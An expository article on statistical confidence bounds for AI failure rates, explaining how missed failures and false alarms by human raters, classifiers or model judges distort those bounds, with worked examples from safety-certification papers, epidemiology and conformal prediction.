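# Statistical guarantees on AI failure rates and the errors of whoever labels the failures

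## What a bound on a failure rate says, and where the labels enter

A statistical guarantee on an AI failure rate is an upper limit on how often a system fails, stated with a level of confidence. For example, a developer might say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand of a chatbot's answers contain instructions for a serious crime. To calculate the limit, developers and auditors run the system many times, decide whether each output is a failure, and put the number of failures into a formula. The formula comes from general statistics, and engineers and medical researchers also use it for safety-critical software and drug trials.

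The *target system* is the system under test. The *criterion* is the written or implied rule for what counts as a failure, and the *labeller* is whoever or whatever applies that rule to an output. A labeller can be a human rater, a trained classifier, a software test or a *model judge*, which is a language model prompted or trained to label another system's outputs.

The *true failure rate*, θ, is the probability that an output of the target system is a failure under the criterion. The *recorded failure rate*, p, is the probability that the labeller marks an output as a failure. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, a paper on certifying language models with imperfect judges, give the two rates separate symbols. They add that most current practice conflates the two by treating a judge's output as ground truth, which they call "blind trust".

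### The bound when the labeller records no failures

Suppose the labeller marks each output as a failure with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it marks none of n outputs is then (1 − p)^n. A large p makes this probability tiny, so a sample without a single mark is evidence against large values of p. The evaluator chooses a tolerated chance of error δ, say 0.05, and looks for the value U at which a sample without marks would have a probability of exactly δ:

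(1 − U)^n = δ, and therefore U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If p were above U, the probability of an unmarked sample would be below δ. U is the *upper confidence bound*, and 1 − δ is the *confidence level*. For 3,000 outputs and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) = 0.000998, or just under 0.1%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for the false alerts of a detector of AI-written text, and calculates that a 95% bound below 0.001 requires at least 2,995 trials without a false alert.

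This is the simplest case of a method that C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. If the labeller marks x outputs instead of none, U is the value at which the probability of seeing x or fewer marks equals δ:

Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) U^k (1 − U)^(n−k) = δ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs out of n. A single recorded failure among the 3,000 raises the bound from 0.10% to about 0.16%. The method uses the binomial distribution itself and no normal approximation, which is why statisticians call it exact, and it remains in current use. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), for instance, applies the one-sided version to the prompts that turn a language model into a safety filter. There the evaluator tests N candidate prompts and wants to pick among them afterwards, so the proof has to divide the tolerated error among all N. With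 20 candidates and an overall δ of 0.05, each gets 0.0025, and the bound for 3,000 unmarked outputs doubles to about 0.2%.

Showing that a failure rate is very small takes many tests. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a short paper from the British defence laboratory Dstl, cites 4.61 million passed tests as the number needed to claim a failure probability of one in a million with 99% confidence. That number comes from the same formula with δ = 0.01.

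Computer scientists often state such results as a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) bound, after a framework that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984 for learning algorithms. "Probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ, and "approximately correct" to a tolerance ε on the error rate. Because (1 − ε)^n is at most e^(−εn), a sample of n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε outputs with no recorded failure is enough to claim a failure rate of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this means 2,996 outputs, one more than the exact calculation requires.

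The confidence level describes the procedure, not the single result. If many evaluators each drew their own sample and computed a bound this way, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above p. This holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings. The bound does not show that p has a 95% probability of being under 0.1% for the system tested. That claim needs a prior distribution, a view of which rates were plausible before the test. The misreading is very common, and a systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reports it even among people with long experience and advanced education.

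### From the recorded rate to the true one

An auditor who has 3,000 outputs and no recorded failures usually wants to say something about failures, and not about marks. Written out, the inference runs like this:

1. The outputs are independent draws from the distribution of interest.
2. Therefore, with 95% confidence, the recorded failure rate p is below 0.1%.
3. The labels match the truth, or at least p is no lower than θ.
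4. Therefore, with 95% confidence, the true failure rate θ is below 0.1%.

The Clopper-Pearson calculation justifies only the step from line 1 to line 2. Its only inputs are n, δ and the number of marks, so it uses neither the text of the outputs nor the criterion. If line 3 is true, line 4 follows, but line 3 is an empirical claim about the labeller that someone has to check.

Line 1 is also an assumption, and it fails fairly often. Mandap and colleagues note that shared prompt lineage can break independence, so 3,000 outputs made from 30 prompts, with 100 samples each, may carry far less information about new prompts than 3,000 outputs from 3,000 prompts. They also require the evaluator to fix the sample size in advance, because someone who stops testing when the results look good needs a different calculation. Ashmore adds that the test inputs must follow the distribution of inputs that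 the software will meet in use. An evaluator can do much to meet these conditions by drawing prompts at random from real traffic and settling n beforehand, but no sampling design makes line 3 true.

Suppose a misconfigured software filter labels every output "no failure". The recorded failure rate p is then zero. An auditor who runs the filter on 3,000 outputs gets an upper bound of 0.1%, which is correct for p, even though the target system's true failure rate θ may be 40%. Running it on 30,000 outputs lowers the bound to 0.01% without changing θ. A larger sample reduces the uncertainty about p, and δ allows only for chance in which outputs are sampled.

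*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for people who summarise drug trials, makes the same point in practical terms. It advises a reviewer who reads that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the trial followed, and for how long. It then introduces the rule of three. The value 3/n depends only on the number of patients, so it would be the same whether a trial examined everyone weekly or waited for complaints.

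Line 3 can hold even if the labeller gets some outputs wrong. For an upper bound on θ, it is enough that p is at least θ. Missed failures lower p and false alarms raise it, so a strict labeller that flags some harmless outputs can meet this condition even if it misses a few harmful ones. A lower bound on θ requires p to be at most θ. A two-sided interval therefore requires p and θ to be equal, or close enough that the difference doesn't matter.

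### A worked case: bounds relative to a safety oracle

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) sets out to certify how probable it is that a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many different answers, and the distribution of interest in line 1 comes from this randomness. The paper defines harm with a *safety oracle*, a function H that takes a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The method needs only black-box access to H, meaning that the evaluator can submit any string and read the result without needing to know how H produced it. The paper's examples of an oracle are a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier and human moderators.

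The paper bounds the probability that H returns 1, which it calls the harmfulness probability. In the terms used above, this is p with the oracle as labeller. The paper has no separate symbol for θ.

For the upper limit, Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which splits δ between its two ends. With no recorded failures, the upper end is 1 − (δ/2)^(1/n), or about 0.12% for 3,000 outputs at 95% confidence. The lower end is zero, which doesn't help someone who suspects that the model can produce a harmful answer but would need millions of samples to see one. Their own contribution is a better lower bound. All possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and the model assigns a probability to each branch. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. Adding up the probabilities of all answers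 that H marks as harmful would give p exactly, but the tree is far too large, so the algorithm explores part of it and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The unexplored part can only add to this sum, so the sum cannot exceed p.

To find harmful branches quickly, the algorithm follows a direction in the model's internal activations that separates 64 harmful from 64 harmless example answers. A poor choice of direction makes the bound looser but never false. The lower bound is *sound*, meaning that it holds with certainty, with no δ, for the given prompt, sampling settings and oracle. This requires that whenever H marks a beginning as harmful, it also marks every continuation as harmful, because the algorithm adds the whole probability of that beginning as soon as it meets it. A word list has this property, because a forbidden word stays in the text. Human moderators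 may not have it, for instance when an answer opens with a dangerous claim and then refutes it. The sum could then exceed the probability that the moderators would mark the finished answer as harmful, and the bound would no longer be sound even relative to H.

The oracles that the paper states for its experiments are word lists. In one experiment, the prompt asks for Python packages for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and H marks any answer that contains "hashcat", "aircrack-ng" or "scapy". With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, ordinary sampling produced no marked answers and gave a 95% interval from 0 to 9.2%. At the most favourable settings, the tree search raised the lower end to 4.3 × 10⁻⁸. A bound that is certain to hold can still be loose. For a prompt about bank robbery, 8.6% of the answers sampled from the larger Llama 3.1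 8B Instruct were marked, with an interval from 2.4% to 20.7%, while the sound lower bound was 4.2 × 10⁻⁹.

The Wi-Fi result proves that the model can name one of three tools in reply to this prompt. Whether it proves anything about harm depends on the word list. Scapy is a general library for handling network traffic, and two of the answers that Nazeri and colleagues print as harmful warn the user that hacking is illegal before mentioning Scapy. For someone who considers those answers acceptable, p counts some answers that θ does not, so the lower bound on p may not hold for θ. An answer that explained an attack step by step without using any of the three names would count as harmless, and the upper bound of 9.2% would not cover it. The paper's conclusion that its harmful samples show that the model "cannot be certified for safety" therefore depends on the word list as much as on the tree.

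### Why researchers assume an oracle

Nazeri and colleagues anticipate part of this. Their paper concerns offline evaluation, in which a developer tests a model before release, and they remark that work in this setting normally assumes access to a safety oracle. They cite earlier papers that made this assumption when studying rare outputs of language models. Because the proof holds for any oracle H, mathematicians can establish the bound without first settling what counts as harm. Whoever uses the bound chooses the oracle and is responsible for that choice.

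The term comes from software engineering. In their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the "test oracle problem" as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Checking behaviour can take up most of the computing time in testing. In the automated test environment that Ashmore describes, the oracle was an executable version of a formal specification. Each processor core ran 320 tests a second with the oracle, while the software under test ran at around a million a second on its own.

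This reply succeeds as a defence of the mathematics, since nothing in the four lines above counts against a theorem about p. It gives less support to the step from p to θ, and how much depends on where the oracle came from. Ashmore's oracle was the specification in executable form. If the criterion is "the program behaves as its specification requires", using such an oracle comes close to applying the criterion itself, and line 3 is true almost by construction. Ashmore treats whether the requirements were right in the first place as outside the scope of testing. A list of three package names is a rougher substitute for "helps someone commit a crime", a criterion that nobody has written down in full, and an evaluator would have to measure how well the two agree.

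*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls the implicit belief in a single ground-truth oracle "an unreasonable assumption" because engineers and users may disagree about what behaviour is correct. It then assumes agreement anyway so that it can proceed with its definitions. People are likely to disagree more sharply about what counts as harm than about whether a control algorithm's output is correct.

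Some recent work bounds the labeller's own error. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) does this for a model judge, defining error as disagreement with a ground-truth function that assigns a fixed yes or no to every pair of prompt and response. Unlike a bound on p, such a bound is evidence for line 3. But to compute it, the evaluator needs ground-truth labels for the certification sample, and those labels must also come from a labeller.

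## How missed failures and false alarms move the bound

A labeller can miss a failure or raise a false alarm over an acceptable output. The *sensitivity*, s, is the share of true failures that the labeller marks as failures, so it misses 1 − s of them. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly marks as failures. Medical papers usually report the *specificity*, which is 1 − f. The true failure rate θ, s and f determine the recorded failure rate p, and whether a bound on p is too low or too high as a bound on θ.

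### The recorded-rate formula

A share θ of the outputs are failures, and the labeller marks a share s of those. The other 1 − θ are acceptable, and the labeller marks a share f of those. Adding the two groups gives

p = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (s − f)θ.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a language model and its model judge with the same three numbers. Epidemiologists use the formula to relate positive tests to infections. For example, *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* multiplies its result by the number of people tested to get the expected number of positives in a survey. Some papers on model judges, including *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), count correct answers instead of failures, so their sensitivity is 1 − f here and their specificity is s.

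Plotted against θ, p is a straight line that runs from f, where the system never fails, to s, where it always fails. The slope is *Youden's J*, J = s − f. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) credits the index to Charles Peirce in 1884 and William Youden in 1950. A perfect labeller has J = 1, and its line is p = θ. If J = 0, the labeller marks failures and acceptable outputs at the same rate, so the line is flat and the marks contain no information about θ, however many there are.

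The slope J matters most for comparisons. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that if the true failure rates of two systems differ by Δθ, their recorded rates differ by JΔθ. With J = 0.6, an improvement of one percentage point is recorded as 0.6 points, provided that s and f are the same for both systems. For a bound on one system, the starting point f matters as much as the slope.

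The formula holds even if the labeller's mistakes aren't random. If a filter catches every harmful answer in English and misses every one in Welsh, s is its average over all harmful answers. But that average has to be taken over the same distribution of outputs that p and θ refer to. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, show this for Pinterest, which uses a language model to label posts and wants to know what share of views go to posts that break its rules. The formula therefore needs s and f to be averages weighted by views, and a set of test posts chosen for convenience can give different values.

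### Missed failures and growing samples

A labeller that never raises a false alarm but misses three failures in ten has f = 0 and s = 0.7. If the target system fails 1% of the time, the recorded rate is 0.7%. The table shows how a one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound changes as the evaluator collects more outputs.

| Outputs | Expected marks | Upper bound from that many marks | Probability that the bound is at least the true 1% |
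|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 1.31% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 70 | 0.85% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 700 | 0.75% | practically 0 |

At every sample size, the bound lies above p at least 95% of the time, as guaranteed. Its coverage of θ is already below 95% with 1,000 outputs and falls sharply as the sample grows. With 1,000 outputs, the standard error of the recorded rate is about 0.26 percentage points, nearly as large as the 0.3-point gap between p and θ, so the bound often covers the true rate by chance. With 100,000 outputs, the standard error is only 0.026 points but the gap is still 0.3, so the extra data makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong rate.

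Survey researchers call this the Big Data Paradox, a name from a 2018 paper by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives it for election polls in which people's willingness to answer is correlated with how they vote. If that correlation and the share of the population sampled stay fixed, the error, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of n.

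*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found the same pattern in real data. The 95% intervals from the smallest of the three surveys it compared, by Axios and Ipsos, contained the official vaccination rate in 10 of 11 cases. The tiny intervals from the far larger Delphi-Facebook survey had practically no chance of coming near the official rate. These surveys were biased by who answered, not by mistaken labels, but a fixed bias has the same effect on a shrinking interval whatever its source.

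For many purposes, 0.75% is close enough to 1%. But with s = 0.1, the same system has a recorded rate of 0.1%, and 100,000 outputs give an upper bound of about 0.12%, roughly an eighth of the true rate.

### When the labeller marks nothing

False alarms can only add to p, so p is at least sθ. An upper bound U on p therefore gives an upper bound of U/s on θ. For the 3,000 unmarked outputs and their bound of 0.1%, this means:

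- θ is at most 0.14% if s is 0.7.
- θ is at most 1% if s is 0.1.
- There is no bound on θ if s could be zero.

The confidence level is still 95% as long as the true s is at least the value the evaluator uses. To get back to a bound of 0.1% on θ, the evaluator needs about 4,300 unmarked outputs if s = 0.7 and about 30,000 if s = 0.1.

Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992), in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, found that the usual calculation gives too much confidence when some failures in software tests go unseen. Testers may still be able to reach the very low bounds that critical systems need, which fits the arithmetic above, since a known s only multiplies the number of tests. But according to Ammann and colleagues, testers cannot necessarily make the confidence level as high as they want without very strong assumptions about the detector, which are unlikely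 to hold in practice. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that the detector is broken and marks nothing. No number of unmarked outputs can reduce that 2%, because a broken detector would produce the same record.

Veterinary authorities face a similar task when they try to show that a country's cattle are free of an infection. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, describe the usual approach. The authority picks a low infection rate and calculates how probable it is that no sampled animal would test positive if the infection were present at that rate. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* does this by putting the recorded-rate formula into the binomial distribution. For n animals without a positive test, the probability is

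(1 − f − Jθ)^n,

with θ now standing for the infection rate.

In this field, researchers usually assume that specificity is perfect. Meletis and colleagues explain that where an infection is absent or rare, vets investigate every positive result until they confirm it or show it to be false. An AI evaluator can do the same by reviewing every mark by hand, which takes little time when there are few marks and brings f close to zero if the reviewers are careful. This review does not improve s, because the missed failures are among the thousands of unmarked outputs that nobody checks.

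The unmarked sample gives some information about f even without a review. If p is below 0.1%, then f(1 − θ) must be too, so either false alarms are rare or almost every output is a failure. But the sample puts no lower limit on s. The misconfigured filter that never marks anything has s = 0 and f = 0, so its line runs flat along the bottom of the graph.

### False alarms and the floor under the recorded rate

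Suppose a labeller with s = 0.9 and f = 1% checks a million outputs from a system that fails once in 10,000 outputs. The labeller marks 90 of the 100 failures and 9,999 of the 999,900 acceptable outputs. The recorded failure rate is about 1.01%, a hundred times the true rate, and fewer than one in a hundred marked outputs is a real failure. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, give the textbook medical example. If a test is 95% accurate for both sick and healthy people and 1% of the population has the disease, only 16% of positive results are correct.

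An uncorrected upper bound is safe here because p is above θ, but it can't show that failures are rare. As long as J is positive, p can't fall below f, so a bound that holds for p stays above 1% at any sample size, even for a system that never fails. If a developer reduces the true failure rate tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, the recorded rate only drops from 1.09% to 1.01%.

Even when an evaluator knows f exactly, detecting rare failures takes far more outputs than it would with a perfect labeller. An evaluator who knew that f was 1% could test whether p was higher than that. To have an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of 0.01% from zero at the 5% significance level, the evaluator would need nearly eight million outputs. With a perfect labeller, about 16,000 outputs would give an 80% chance of seeing at least one failure, which is enough to prove that θ is not zero. Real failures at this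 rate raise p by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so the test can't detect them if f is uncertain by even that much.

Rare failures are the hardest case because f has to be small compared with θ, and not just small. Dividing the error by the true rate gives

(p − θ)/θ = f/θ − (1 − s + f).

As θ shrinks, the first term grows without limit. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when f and θ are both 0.1% and s is 0.9, the recorded rate is about 90% too high and roughly half of the marked failures are false alarms. Pinterest therefore writes its labelling prompts to minimise false alarms while keeping sensitivity above a set level, and its staff check any sudden rise in the measured rate before trusting it.

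That priority makes sense for a chart that tracks a trend, but for a safety guarantee, an overestimate is the less dangerous error. If a labeller has s = 0.1 and no false alarms, the true failure rate is ten times the recorded one, and any bound close to the recorded rate is wrong. By this formula, though, the recorded rate is only 90% too low, which looks no worse than the Pinterest example.

A Covid-19 antibody study shows both problems in real data. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, and 50 of them, or 1.5%, were positive. After adjusting for demographic differences between the sample and the county, they reported that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had been infected, at least 50 times the number of confirmed cases. In earlier trials, the test had given 2 false positives on 401 samples known to be negative. This suggests a false alarm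 rate f of 0.5%, but is just about compatible with 1.5%. At that rate, false alarms alone would produce 50 positives. Gelman and Carpenter reanalysed the study without the demographic adjustment and got a 95% interval from 0 to 1.8%. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* found that the share of positives who had been infected could lie almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

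Gelman and Carpenter then added more validation studies and allowed the test's accuracy to vary between them. The upper end of the interval rose to 16%. Only three studies had measured sensitivity, so the model could not rule out a sensitivity as low as 6.5%, and if 15% of people were infected, a test with a sensitivity of 10% would find only 1.5% positive. Gelman and Carpenter didn't believe the test was that bad, and when they assumed that sensitivity varied less between studies, the interval shrank to between 0.1% and 2.1%. The count of 50 positives was the same throughout, but it cannot determine θ, s and f together, so the width of the interval depended on what the analysts knew or assumed about the test.

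### Why "95% agreement with humans" is not enough

Developers often justify using a labeller by reporting how often it agrees with human reviewers. Suppose the reviewers are right, and they find 50 failures in an audit sample of 1,000 outputs. Labeller A marks no outputs as failures. Labeller B marks all 50 failures, but also marks 50 acceptable outputs as failures. Both agree with the reviewers on 950 of the 1,000 outputs, or 95%.

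The true failure rate is 5%. Labeller A records 0%, and its upper bound from these 1,000 outputs is 0.3%, which is badly wrong. Labeller B records 10%, with an upper bound of about 12%, which is correct but more than twice as high as it needs to be. Agreement depends on the sum of the two kinds of error, (1 − s)θ + f(1 − θ). The bias in the recorded rate depends on their difference:

p − θ = f(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ.

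The difference between the shares of false alarms and missed failures cannot be larger than their sum, so 95% agreement shows that p and θ are within five percentage points of each other on the outputs that the reviewers checked. That is useful for a system that fails 40% of the time, but of little use for a claim that failures are below 0.1%. If one output in a thousand is a failure, a labeller that never marks an output as a failure agrees with the reviewers 99.9% of the time.

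Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, report a less extreme case from their own evaluations. Two model judges labelled 1,000 outputs, 20% of which were failures. The judges labelled 83% and 84% of the outputs correctly, but their sensitivities were only 0.25 and 0.20. By the paper's counts, the first judge recorded a failure rate of 7% and the second 4%.

Some evaluators report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what is expected by chance. Collot and colleagues object that kappa and similar measures also depend on how common failures are, and can fall towards zero when failures are rare, even if the judge detects failures well. They recommend J or the equivalent *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

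J suits their purpose of comparing language models, but a high J does not make the recorded failure rate trustworthy. In another of their examples, 8.3% of the outputs were failures. One judge had s = 0.76, f = 0.15 and an accuracy of 85%, while the other had s = 0.57, f = 0.08 and an accuracy of 90%. The first has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49, so it preserves more of any difference between two models. But it recorded a failure rate of 19.6%, while the second recorded 11.6%, much closer to the true 8.3%. A J of 0.7 can mean that a labeller misses 30% of failures and raises no false alarms, or that it catches every failure and marks 30% of acceptable outputs as failures, so an auditor needs s and f separately to know which way the bound is wrong.

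### Whether the two errors cancel out

Since the two kinds of error push p in opposite directions, one might hope that a reasonably good labeller ends up near the right answer. The two errors cancel exactly if f(1 − θ) = (1 − s)θ. Solving for θ gives a single value,

θ* = f/(1 − s + f).

For the labeller with s = 0.9 and f = 1%, θ* is 9.1%. If the system fails less often than that, the recorded rate is too high, and if it fails more often, the recorded rate is too low. A true rate of 1% gives a recorded rate of 1.9%, and a true rate of 20% gives 18.8%.

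Lee and colleagues tested how much protection this offers. They simulated a judge that catches 70% of failures (s = 0.7) and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable outputs (f = 0.1), so its missed failures and false alarms cancel out when the true failure rate is 25%. They tried 21 true rates between 0 and 100% and drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 outputs for each. At all but a few of these rates, the uncorrected 95% interval almost never contained the true rate.

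A developer could try to tune a labeller so that its errors cancel, but would need to know θ, which the evaluation is meant to estimate. The errors would also stop cancelling once the system changed. If the developer of the system that fails 9.1% of the time brought θ down to 1%, the recorded rate would be almost double the true one.

Still, θ* is useful for checking an uncorrected bound. Suppose J is positive and the upper bound U on p is below θ*. If p is below U, then θ is also below θ*, because p rises with θ and equals it only at θ*. Below θ*, p is at least θ, so U is also a valid upper bound on θ. If U is above θ*, this argument fails and θ may be higher than U.

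The safe region shrinks as the labeller raises fewer false alarms. With s = 0.9, reducing f from 0.1% to 0.01% moves θ* from about 1% to about 0.1%. A developer who reduces a filter's false alarms to make it less irritating can therefore make a safe uncorrected bound unsafe, even though the filter misses no more failures than before. An evaluator who knows s and f well enough to locate θ* can also solve the formula for θ and correct the estimate.

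## Random, systematic and adversarial label errors in learning and conformal guarantees

A labeller's mistakes affect the recorded failure rate only through the averages s and f. But developers also use labels to train classifiers and to set thresholds for safety filters, and there the pattern of the mistakes matters as much as their number. Theorists distinguish four patterns:

- Random flips at a fixed rate. A tired reviewer presses the wrong key on 2% of outputs, whatever they contain, so s = 0.98 and f = 0.02.
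- Error rates that depend on the true class. A reviewer who marks an answer only when certain of the harm might miss 30% of failures and never raise a false alarm, so s = 0.7 and f = 0.
- Error rates that depend on the particular output. The filter that catches harmful answers in English and misses them in Welsh is an example.
- Errors chosen by an adversary. A contractor who wants a system to pass could leave unmarked exactly those failures that would reveal its weakness.

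### Training on labels with random flips

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) worked out how many examples a learner needs when each label is wrong with probability η, for any η below one half. They illustrate the problem with a customs official who searches every traveller for a while and must then recognise smugglers by sight. The official chooses among N candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and wants to find, with probability 1 − δ, a rule that misjudges at most a share ε of travellers.

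If every search gives the right answer, the official can throw out any rule that disagrees with even one example. The PAC bound for a sample without failures then applies to each rule. With δ divided among all N rules, m = ln(N/δ)/ε examples are enough. For 1,000 rules and Angluin and Laird's values of ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, the official needs 55 travellers.

Wrong labels break this method, because even the right rule will disagree with some of them. Angluin and Laird instead pick the rule with the fewest disagreements. Let d be the share of travellers that a rule misjudges. The rule disagrees with a label if exactly one of the two is wrong, so its expected rate of disagreement is

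d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + (1 − 2η)d.

This is the recorded-rate formula with s = 1 − η and f = η. The flips shrink the differences between rules but don't change their order, so the right rule still has the lowest rate of disagreement. Without noise, the right rule has a rate of 0% and a rule that misjudges 10% of travellers has a rate of 10%. At η = 0.2 the rates are 20% and 26%, and at η = 0.4 they are 40% and 42%.

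The number of examples needed to tell two such rates apart grows with the inverse square of the gap, so random flips multiply it by 1/(1 − 2η)². That factor is about 2.8 at η = 0.2 and 25 at η = 0.4. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, gives a sufficient sample of

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

For the customs official, this bound gives 576 travellers at η = 0, about 1,600 at η = 0.2 and about 14,400 at η = 0.4. At η = 0.5 the labels carry no information, so no sample is large enough. Most of the jump from 55 to 576 comes from the proof, not the noise. This bound grows with 1/ε², and Angluin and Laird note that Laird later found one that grows only with 1/ε.

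### Why averaging does not rescue measurement

A classifier can therefore become more accurate than the labels it learned from, but its developers won't see this if they test it on more labels of the same kind. With η = 0.2, a perfect classifier has a recorded error rate of 20%. A classifier with a true error rate of 2% has a recorded rate of 21.2%, and more test labels would not bring that figure closer to 2%.

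Training only requires the learner to find the rule with the fewest disagreements, and random flips don't change how the rules rank. Measuring a failure rate requires the disagreement rate itself, which the flips shift. If the developers know η exactly, they can solve the formula for the true rate d. If they only know that η lies between 18% and 21%, a recorded rate of 21.2% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 5%.

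Angluin and Laird show how to estimate η from the noisy labels alone. The right rule disagrees with a share η of the labels and every other rule disagrees with more, so the lowest rate of disagreement is an estimate of η. The method assumes that one of the candidates is exactly right, which a developer can rarely assume about classifiers of harmful answers. If η is 20% and the best classifier available has an error rate of 2%, the method returns 21.2% and counts all of it as label noise.

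### When averaging fails in training too

Averaging helps a learner only if the labels on each kind of output are right more often than wrong. Suppose a labeller marks a random 40% of failures and never marks a correct output as a failure. Its Youden's J is 0.4, so its labels carry information, but it labels most failures of every kind "no failure". The rule that disagrees least with these labels therefore marks nothing as a failure.

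When label errors depend on the output, a learner can choose the wrong rule even if most labels are right. In an example adapted from Angluin and Laird, every output is a failure, 10% of type a and 90% of type b, and the labeller misses 60% of type a and 48% of type b. The right rule marks every output as a failure and disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that marks only type b disagrees with 47.2%, so the learner chooses it, although it is wrong about 10% of the outputs. A larger sample makes this choice more certain.

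An adversary needs far fewer wrong labels. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study a learner that asks for examples of failures and of acceptable outputs. With probability η, an adversary who knows the true criterion and the learner's internal state replaces the requested example with any other. For almost any set of candidate rules, they prove that no learner can guarantee an error below ε unless

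η < ε/(1 + ε).

An error of 10% is possible only if the adversary controls less than 9.1% of the examples. For an error of 0.1%, the limit is just under 0.1%. These limits hold at any sample size and with any amount of computing power.

The proof constructs two situations that look the same to the learner. Suppose some answers are plainly harmful, some plainly harmless, and the rest give medical or legal advice. Either medical advice counts as a failure and legal advice is acceptable, or the reverse. If medical advice is the failure, an honest batch of 100 failures might contain 90 plainly harmful answers and 10 pieces of medical advice, and the adversary adds 10 pieces of legal advice. If legal advice is the failure, the honest batch contains 10 pieces of legal advice instead, and the adversary adds 10 pieces of medical advice. Either way, the learner receives 90 plainly harmful answers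 and 10 of each kind of advice. The adversary does the same with the acceptable outputs, so the learner can only guess which kind of advice is the failure. A wrong guess misjudges 10% of the failures, although the adversary added only 10 of the 110 examples, or 9.1%.

Random errors at the same rate would have fallen on all four kinds of answer and left most labels on each kind correct, whereas the adversary puts every error where it exactly cancels the honest labels. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still treats the share of corrupted examples as essentially a lower bound on the error of any learner in such models. Kearns and Li also show that the same limit applies to random flips if the learner sees only examples labelled as failures. A developer who trains a filter on a collection of reported failures therefore loses much of the protection of averaging, even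 if nobody is trying to mislead the developer.

### Conformal prediction with noisy calibration labels

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators proposed in 1999, replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability 1 − α. It starts from a score that is high when the classifier finds a label implausible:

1. The evaluator collects n labelled examples that the classifier has not seen, the *calibration data*, and computes the score of each example's label.
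2. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, this is the 901st.
3. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration data, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The prediction set therefore contains the true label at least 90% of the time, a share called *coverage*. With noisy calibration labels, the argument guarantees 90% coverage of the label the labeller would have given.

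Whether the sets contain the true label more or less often than the noisy one depends on how the noise changes the scores. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, using 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on one person's labels, which differed from the majority vote on about 5% of the images, and checked how often the sets contained the majority's label. Coverage was 90%, as intended, with clean labels and about 93% with the single annotator's labels. A good classifier usually gives a wrong label a low probability, so the label gets a high score and pushes the threshold up. If all the wrong labels had fallen outside the sets, coverage of the true labels would have been 0.90/0.95, or just under 95%.

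The same group simulated ten classes and flipped 5% of the labels. Uniform flips raised an ideal classifier's coverage to around 94%, but flips from the rarest class to the most common one pushed coverage below the target. Examples of a rare class tend to have high scores under their true label and lower ones under the common label, so mislabelling them replaces high scores with lower ones, which lowers the threshold. Coverage also fell for numerical predictions when the noise pulled the values towards their mean.

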